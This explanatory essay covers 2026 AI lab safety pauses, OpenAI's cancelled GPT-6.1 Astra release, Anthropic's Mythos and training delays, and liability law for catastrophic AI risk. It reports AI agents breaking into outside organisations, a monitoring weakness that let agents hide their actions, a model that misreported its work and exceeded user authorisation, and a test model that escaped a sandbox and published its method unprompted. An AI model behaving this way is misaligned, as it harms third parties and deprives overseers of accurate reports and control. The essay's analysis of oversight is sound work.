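On 22 October, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, published a review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had carried out as a pilot earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

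OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. Their review took place before training resumed on 1 October, so it does not show that the weaknesses were still there at that point. Outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the fixes, and its claim may not cover everything in its research systems.

OpenAI has also been searching its records for earlier incidents, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but the number suggests that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs a company called Every, had said in August that researchers were worried because the problem seemed older and more widespread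 than they first thought. His remark was second-hand, but the notices support it. Anthropic and Meta had reported similar escapes during their own tests.

When OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, it was therefore estimating the risk from an incomplete record. An estimate based on one known attack would have been too low if dozens of smaller ones had so far gone unnoticed.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

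On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said this decision was separate from the pause, because GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models whose training it had paused.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to go beyond what users had authorised, by continuing without asking permission or by turning to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also reports her remarks, including that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

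The two faults make each other worse. With an honest report, a user can see that an agent has overstepped and undo the damage, but a dishonest report hides it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent oversteps in 2 per cent of its tasks and admits it nine times in ten. The user then misses an unauthorised action in 0.2 per cent of tasks. If the agent oversteps in 4 per cent and admits it half the time, the user misses one in 2 per cent. Overstepping has doubled, but hidden overstepping has risen tenfold.

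GPT-6.1 Astra was also better at completing complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a job is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards a model for finishing a job may also reward it for ignoring restrictions that stand in the way. If so, the same training could have produced both the improvement and the fault, and OpenAI could not easily have removed the fault without losing the improvement.

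The cancellation had a commercial cost, since it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched its Sonnet 5.5 model. OpenAI's annual revenue rate had passed 40 billion dollars in August, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*. The company still hoped to list its shares, and investors in such a company expect growth. A model that does more work without supervision is an obvious way to provide it.

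Customers already had recent alternatives when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before the cancellation, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The cancellation therefore delayed an improvement but did not take away anything people were using. OpenAI was also about to list its shares, which gave it a strong reason to avoid another scandal. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* lists further pressures that week. A Senate subcommittee was preparing a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks.

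Sam Altman said on television that the decision was part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised OpenAI for cancelling the release and being open about it, but regretted that the cancellation had been necessary. He thought models were coming out too fast anyway and that OpenAI could do without one release.

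The decision was better than the launch of the flattering GPT-4o. This time the tests measured the faulty behaviour, and OpenAI acted on the results before any customer had the model, as it had promised after that episode.

OpenAI plans to find out why the model got worse and to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, which may produce later versions of GPT-6. It has not published the score that a new version would need for release, so outsiders cannot tell how far short GPT-6.1 Astra fell or whether the standard will stay the same.

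### Safety cases and the burden of proof

The day after the cancellation, OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning and said it was working towards *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, so that a developer would need such an argument, backed by evidence, before starting a frontier training run.

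A safety case changes what happens when nobody knows whether a system is dangerous. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required safeguards before release for models whose dangerous abilities reached the "High" level, and during development as well for those at the "Critical" level. If tests did not find such abilities, safeguards were not required and work could continue. With a safety case, the developer has to show that the run is safe enough, so a lack of evidence becomes a reason to wait.

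Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous fault, and the available tests would find such a fault half the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance of a fault falls only to about 5.3 per cent. A developer that continues unless it finds a reason to stop would go ahead. A developer that has to show that the chance is below 1 per cent would need tests that find at least 91 per cent of such faults, or some other evidence, and getting either would take money and time.

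In August, OpenAI tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had a critical ability.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the measures that would support the argument. Developers would clean up training data, penalise models that cheat, and set thresholds for blocking a run if the model seems to recognise that it is being tested. They would keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. They would stop automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good could learn to hide its intentions from the people monitoring it.

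The argument also has to show that these protections don't fail together. OpenAI relies on alignment to make bad behaviour unlikely, security to contain it and monitoring to detect it. If each fails independently in 1 case in 10, all three fail in 1 case in 1,000. But if a single weakness defeats both security and monitoring in 1 case in 20, all three fail in at least 1 case in 200. METR and Redwood found that agents could have hidden their actions, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

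OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. OpenAI had called GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor its most aligned model to date, yet Astra was less honest. Evidence about one model may be of little use in judging the next, so a developer may have to rebuild much of its safety case for each training run.

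The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not the use or release of a finished model. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its staff, and again before release. OpenAI accepts that this slows its releases.

However, OpenAI still judges its own argument. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In aviation and nuclear power, a company has to persuade a regulator that can refuse permission. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, but an explanation helps most when someone without a stake in the schedule can reject it. For example, an outside judge could refuse to count METR and Redwood's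 unverified fixes as evidence until someone checked them.

### Did safety prevail over the schedule?

OpenAI's supporters can point out that it stopped work when its main rival had not, accepted a continuing drain on its computing power, and withheld a more capable model just before a conference where it might have announced the model. In August, Mia Glaese, whom Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* describes as OpenAI's head of research, said the company was committed to higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the September pause had hurt it competitively and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

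On a sceptical reading, OpenAI acted only after its agents had broken into other people's systems, and then paused for as short a time as it could. This reading fits the two pauses better than the cancelled release. OpenAI already had safeguards that it thought would have prevented the July attack, but it had not yet extended its monitoring to all the relevant work when the attack harmed outsiders. The second pause came after the first set of repairs had failed. OpenAI kept releasing models, including two in the same week as the September breach.

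The shortness of the pauses is weaker evidence, because the value of a pause depends on what the developer learns from it. OpenAI used 11 days well, finding faults in nearly all of its remaining outside connections, but it was still finding so many that a longer search would probably have found more. The strongest criticism is that OpenAI neither published evidence that its search had stopped finding serious faults nor waited for an outsider to confirm the repairs.

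A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI could have afforded to wait. At 40 billion dollars a year, 11 days of revenue comes to about 1.2 billion dollars. That figure probably overstates the cost of the pause, because customers kept paying for existing models, but it would be too low if a rival gained a lasting lead. At that cost, the pause breaks even if it lowers the probability of a disaster that kills 1 million people by about 1 in 8,000. Waiting another 11 days for independent checks would have had to lower the probability by the same amount again to break even.

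The sum is quite different if the harm is limited to incidents like those already found. If 100 organisations each lost $1 million, the total would be $100 million, a twelfth of the cost of the pause. On that view, OpenAI did more than a comparison of costs required. The case for a long pause therefore depends on whether the incidents were the main danger or an early sign of a larger one. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world, which makes it harder to defend restarting before anyone outside the company had checked its repairs.

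## Anthropic's delayed release and delayed training run, 2026

Anthropic twice delayed its own work in 2026 though no disaster had prompted either delay, whereas OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had broken into other people's systems. In April Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. In November it put off training its next model to improve security first. Between these delays, Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests, and the company paused some training in response.

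### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used programs and write code to exploit them, with little human help. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) quotes the company's warning that such abilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who committed to deploying them safely".

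An early version of the model had also alarmed its testers. They put it in a sealed environment and asked it to break out and send a message to Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic. It did so, and it also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

Anthropic gave access to the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, worked directly with Anthropic in Project Glasswing. The company also donated $100 million worth of access for organisations to check their own systems.

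The repairs made this delay valuable. Once a software company has closed a flaw and its users have installed the update, no attacker can exploit that flaw, whatever model they have, so the benefit lasts even after a rival catches up. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that by October Anthropic considered a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting flaws. The 50 organisations had a head start of about six months.

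Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. On 21 October Amodei defended the company's record against criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt it commercially. One was waiting until June to release a model of this class, although Anthropic had first had such models in February. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

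That estimate comes from the person with the most reason to make the sacrifice look large. Ordinary testing would have taken up some of the four months anyway, and Anthropic did not choose all of the delay. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #167* that by early May the White House had vetoed a plan to give more organisations access to Mythos. Anthropic could also keep using the model in its own research, so it probably gave up more in sales than in progress. Its sales were still growing fast, and Mowshowitz put its revenue at a rate of 44 billion dollars a year while Mythos was still off the market.

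If selling Mythos would have raised that revenue by a fifth, keeping it off sale for four months cost about 3 billion dollars. The delay would break even if the repairs prevented about 30 attacks that would each have done 100 million dollars of damage. The repairs could plausibly have prevented that many, since the model had found thousands of serious flaws in the world's most widely used software, but nobody can count the attacks they prevented.

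The nearest precedent is from 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 for fear of mass-produced misinformation, a fear that turned out to be exaggerated. Romero is still unsure whether that was a marketing gimmick. He thinks Mythos is different because Anthropic knew exactly what its model could do, whereas OpenAI did not know what GPT-2 might do. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, admits that he is taking Anthropic's word for the danger, but argues that a false claim would have backfired quickly because some of the world's largest technology firms were working with the model.

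### Breaches during tests

Withholding a model from customers does not protect anyone from the developer's own tests. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic declined to identify them. For the tests, the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. In one case, the set-up of a third-party test environment was partly at fault. One of the models was Mythos 5, from the same family as the model that Anthropic had withheld to protect other people's software.

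At the end of August, Anthropic said it had responded by pausing training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and gave pretraining researchers security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each team that moved had to meet set security conditions before returning to its old job.

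Those conditions are better than a fixed date because they make the length of the pause depend on the repairs. The pause was only partial, and Anthropic continued to work on new models through the autumn.

### METR's review of Anthropic's speed

The evidence for that comes from METR, which had also helped to review OpenAI's internal systems. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October, and published their report on 5 November. They found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

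METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but warned that this estimate was very uncertain. Researchers mostly used the models as assistants and still directed the work themselves.

The acceleration is clearest in models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration without them at 1.7 times.

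METR's figure may be too high, since the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR also gave little weight to the company's informal polls, in which staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. A person can finish a task much faster without the whole company speeding up by nearly as much, because other steps take as long as before.

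Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR says it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions did make METR's work harder to check, but that explaining what drives the acceleration could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That danger is real, but a company could use the same argument to withhold almost anything about its research.

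The finding matters for Anthropic's remaining promises to delay, which apply to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. METR estimated that the company had made roughly two years of historical progress in the past year, though it used a different comparison period. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

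### The delayed training run

Amodei announced the second delay in his essay of 30 November. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its *weights*, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Amodei said that no incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the decision. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security work has not progressed enough by January.

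Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Nolan reports that they will stay there indefinitely. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders of the teams that build its models. According to Mathur, Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing other companies' software with its own, and, before adopting a new training method, checks whether it would make models harder to monitor.

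The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that searches with AI were finding similar numbers across the industry. The count does not show how many were serious, but it suggests that Anthropic's systems were easier to attack than the company had known while it already held models worth stealing. That is a good reason to finish the repairs before creating a more valuable model.

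Two further steps limit what Anthropic does with models it has already trained. It has put off the general release of some of them until it is better at detecting misuse. And for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. The three steps all leave some work running:

| Step | What stops or waits | What carries on |
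|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | the next large model, until January or longer | smaller research and development projects |
| Hold on general releases | some frontier models, until misuse detection improves | releases of other models |
| 14-day wait | capability research that uses the newest model | safety research with that model, and capability research with older ones |

Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller projects and safety work are exempt. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept updating its best models in recent months.

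### What six weeks costs

Amodei called the delay "very substantial". He says American companies lead Chinese ones by at most 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is about 12 to 23 per cent of that. If Anthropic has a three-month lead over another American company, six weeks would be nearly half of it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, equalled Anthropic's latest public model on one index of ability and trailed it by three points on another, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

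The delay probably costs less money than these percentages suggest. Six weeks of Anthropic's sales come to about 5 billion dollars at May's revenue rate, but the company keeps selling its existing models. If the new model would have added a fifth to revenue, launching it six weeks late costs about 1 billion dollars. The delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of a disaster that kills 1 million people, at a cost of 10 trillion dollars, by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. Revenue has probably grown since May, and losing a lead for good could cost far more, so the true cost may be several times higher. Anthropic can also use some of the idle computing power for other work, which makes a delay before pretraining cheaper than one that interrupts it.

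If METR is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in 12, so a six-week delay loses it more progress than it once would have. The delay would still have little effect on its overall pace. Even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, which it has not done, in a year it would make as much progress as it used to make in about 21 months.

### The rise in the share price

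Anthropic had just gone public, so investors put a price on the company on the day of the announcement. It had filed its prospectus in October (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). American law requires a prospectus to set out the main risks to investors. Unlike a share price, this list need not include a number, because the company does not have to say how likely each risk is. Investors can sue over an omission, so the company has a reason to list as many risks as it can.

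On 30 November the shares closed 15.9 per cent higher, at $106.45, according to the Associated Press report on WPXI. The company was worth about $1.3 trillion, so the rise added roughly $200 billion. Launching a product six weeks late could not plausibly make a company that much more valuable, so most of the rise probably had other causes. This weakens the argument, which a supporter of delay could make, that investors had read all the warnings and still saw caution as cheap, or even as good for business.

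There were several possible explanations for the rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay. The shares had first traded at $111.50 on 19 November and had fallen as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). By the last close before the essay, they had recovered by about 24 per cent from that low. The wider market had dropped so far the week before that President Trump stepped in to have Nvidia's chief executive reinstated. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* also reports that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Nolan reports that rumours spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat widely used encryption. Such news could easily make investors think more highly of the company's technology. The shares opened only about 7 per cent up on the morning of the essay, so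 more than half of the day's gain came later.

Purchases by *index funds*, which buy every share on a given list, may also have helped, but the timing fits badly. Nasdaq announced on 3 December that Anthropic would join its index of 100 large companies on 21 December, and the shares rose 8.3 per cent that day. JPMorgan expected index funds to buy about 12.7 billion dollars' worth. Investors who knew the fast-entry rules could have bought by 30 November, though The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that SpaceX fell nearly 7 per cent on the day it joined.

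The share price could not have measured a cost of this size even if there had been no other news. A loss of 1 billion dollars is less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's value, and 5 billion is about 0.4 per cent. Only a small part of the shares was available to trade, and the price often moved by 8 per cent or more in a day. The rise therefore does not show whether the delay was cheap or moderately expensive. It also reflects only what the owners stand to gain or lose.

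### Whether the steps are large enough

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September call for a slowdown to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude lead to a system that Anthropic can no longer stop, in which case six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days.

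His calculation is generous to Anthropic because it assumes no progress during each wait. METR's list suggests that the company finishes a new internal model about every six weeks, so the newest model would be unavailable for capability research about a third of the time. If research runs at 2 times the old speed with the newest model and 1.8 times with the previous one, the wait lowers the average to about 1.93, a slowdown of roughly 3 per cent.

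The wait is meant both to slow research and to give safety researchers two weeks with a model before it helps shape its successor. OpenAI's 11-day pause suggests that two weeks is long enough to find serious faults, but not to show that none remain. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step", and he would like the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

Häggström objects to Anthropic's unwillingness to adopt the longer wait alone. In his view, a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. RogerDearnaley argues against this position in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The comment supposes there is about an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the most powerful systems quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else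 does, which makes stopping alone a bad bet.

Those invented figures also apply to a short delay. If a six-week delay gave a rival a 5 per cent chance of getting there first, it would lower the overall risk as long as it cut Anthropic's own risk from 20 per cent to below about 19 per cent. If it gave the rival a 20 per cent chance, Anthropic would have to cut its own risk to below 15 per cent. A modest delay can therefore make sense even to someone who thinks stopping would be a mistake.

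Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's standards are high enough, even if they are better than its rivals'. He reads Amodei as believing that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk acceptably small, but he finds no argument for this in the essay. He also worries less than Amodei about China catching up, and he wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part.

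Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, Nolan reports, and some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to AI systems that build their own successors. On the day the shares went on sale, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Delaying general releases does not address the concern about AI building its successors, because the models that speed up the research are already in use inside the company. The delayed training run and the 14-day wait address it only slightly.

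### Whether anyone can check

Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and be spending the winter on later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. METR found that an unreleased model finished training in September or October, which is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it. Jacob Young, another commenter, replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public claim if it were false.

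Outside evaluators would be a better safeguard than a whistleblower. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with *embedded evaluators*, independent experts with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes this but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who could see what Anthropic's computing clusters were running could confirm within days that no large pretraining run had begun.

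It will be harder to check whether Anthropic is right to start again. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the company is not satisfied in January, and to stop altogether if he ever concludes that nobody can build powerful AI safely. Mowshowitz asks how Amodei would find that out. Outsiders will have the same problem judging the smaller decision in January unless Anthropic says what level of security and alignment it was waiting for.

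## Liability and safety laws: who pays when the harm is large and spread out

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided how long to wait, and the people who would suffer from a mistake had no say. The law can give those people some influence. Courts can make a developer pay for harm it has caused, which gives every developer a reason to avoid causing it. Legislatures can also set rules that apply before any harm happens.

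### The Learned Hand rule

Under the law of negligence, someone who injures others through carelessness has to pay for the damage. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of carelessness in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge carrying flour, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a New York pier and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

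Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability $P$ that the barge would break away, the size $L$ of the resulting injury, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

$$B < P \times L$$

The court held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, and left it with a third of the loss from the sinking. The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and Hand treated the "inevitable haste and bustle" as a reason for more care, because it made an accident more likely. The same reasoning would count against a developer that blamed its rivals for a rushed release.

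In the worked example from the background section, a delay costs $5 billion and cuts the risk of a million deaths by 0.2 percentage points. Those deaths are valued at $10 trillion, so the delay prevents an expected loss of $20 billion. A developer that goes ahead without the delay is therefore negligent, unless the court also counts the $20 billion of benefits that users would receive late.

### Why the threat of a lawsuit weakens as the harm grows

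A company cannot pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The judgment proof problem* (1986), and Shavell (2005) explains that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care. The problem is worse for small companies. If a start-up worth $20 billion could make its model safer for $100 million, it would break even if this cut the probability of the harm by 0.5 percentage points, while society would break even at 0.001 points. The start-up's threshold is 500 times society's, compared with ten times for the trillion-dollar developer in the worked example.

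Negligence law partly makes up for this, because a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose waiting lowers the probability of the disaster from 0.6 to 0.4 per cent. A developer worth $1 trillion that carelessly goes ahead faces expected damages of $6 billion, or 0.6 per cent of everything it owns. Waiting costs $5 billion and removes the liability, so the developer waits. But if the victims have only a 50 per cent chance of proving their case, the expected damages fall to $3 billion and the developer goes ahead.

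Causation is often hard to prove. The families suing OpenAI have to show that ChatGPT contributed to a death that might have happened anyway. If a terrorist group used a model to design a weapon, investigators might never learn which model it was. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who never reach court from those who do but cannot pay. A developer could avoid paying in full for either reason. When millions of people each lose a little, few will find a lawsuit worthwhile, as Olson's argument about large groups predicts.

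If a misaligned AI killed everyone, its developer would pay nothing because nobody would be left to sue. The loss of life would be about 8,000 times as large as in a disaster that killed a million people.

### Making developers pay in advance

One remedy is to require insurance, since companies tend to buy too little when they can choose. In Shavell's 1986 example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm gets poor value from full cover, because 70% of the premium pays for damage that would otherwise fall on the victims. If the law made the trillion-dollar developer insure against the whole $10 trillion, a fair premium would be $60 billion if it went ahead and $40 billion if it waited. Waiting would cost the developer $5 billion and save it $20 billion in premiums.

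That result depends on the insurer knowing whether the developer has waited and how much safer the model has become. Shavell's *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* finds that compulsory insurance encourages care when insurers can observe it, but weakens the incentive when they cannot. A careless developer would then pay the same premium as a careful one, and the insurer would pay for the damage. No insurer could pay $10 trillion, about a third of annual American output, so a real policy would have a much lower limit. Lawmakers could instead require developers to own a minimum amount of assets, but that would keep some poorer companies from doing useful work.

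In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He wants courts to make developers pay for this risk before such a disaster happens. When a smaller accident shows that a developer has been running the larger risk, the court would award *punitive damages* on top of compensation.

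In the worked example, the developer could never pay $9 trillion of the harm, so the extra 0.2 percentage points of risk add an expected loss of $18 billion that it does not bear. If going ahead has a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller, related accident, a court would have to add $180 billion to the damages for that accident to make the developer bear that loss. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the court would have to add $1.8 trillion, which the company does not have. Weil accepts that liability can deter a large incident only if smaller incidents of the same kind are more likely.

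The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like the sort of near miss Weil has in mind. If it did $100 million of damage, a punitive award of $180 billion would be 1,800 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional, so Weil's proposal would need a large change in the law. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and if experts' estimates differed tenfold, the resulting awards would too.

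Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil agreed with this objection in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and said the size of the award should depend heavily on how strongly the two risks are correlated. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he conceded that liability cannot easily handle a disaster that comes without warning. He also conceded that it would not be feasible to hold a leading laboratory liable for harm done by rivals it had provoked into moving faster.

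Weil would also apply *strict liability*, under which whoever creates certain dangers pays for the harm even if they were careful. His examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are a builder who uses dynamite and a neighbour who keeps a tiger. Victims of an AI system would not have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take, which may be impossible when nobody knows how to make the system safe. The developer would also have to take into account the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution, and might decide not to build the system.

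For a company that cannot pay in full, however, strict liability can weaken the reason to wait. If the trillion-dollar developer waited, it would still face $4 billion in expected damages, because a 0.4 per cent risk remains. Waiting would cost it $9 billion in total, compared with $6 billion for going ahead. Strict liability therefore works better with insurance or punitive damages, and Weil combines all three. A notice from Harvard College (2026) for one of his talks describes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities, which would apply to a small company with a dangerous model.

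Some of Weil's opponents also want strong AI rules. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard liability as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on others.

### California's attempt to require reasonable care

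California came close to writing the negligence test into a law on catastrophic AI risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It defined *critical harm* as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes a model commits with little human oversight; or other harms of comparable severity.

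Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms, and could not have released a model or put it to commercial use if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing one. Both phrases come from negligence law, so the bill in effect required developers to weigh risk against cost, although it set no figure for an acceptable risk. A court could also have compared a developer's precautions with those of similar companies. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down. Developers would also have needed yearly outside audits from 2026 and would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

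The bill partly addressed the judgment-proof problem by requiring courts to ignore corporate structures designed to escape liability. Its penalties were modest, at up to 10 per cent of the price of the computing power used in training for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a $100 million training run, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The state could also have sought damages and a court order to stop the violation.

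Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, called it a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law commitments large companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after the legislature made some of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

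OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate AI instead. Other critics worried that the bill would harm open models, which anyone can download and modify, because the original developer might be held liable for what others did with them. The bill limited this risk by treating anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantial further training as a developer in their own right.

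The cost of compliance looks small beside the harms the bill covered. If compliance cost $5 million per model, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points in the chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people would be enough to break even. Critics worried more that useful models would go unreleased, a loss that is much harder to estimate.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks.

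### From a duty of care to a duty to report

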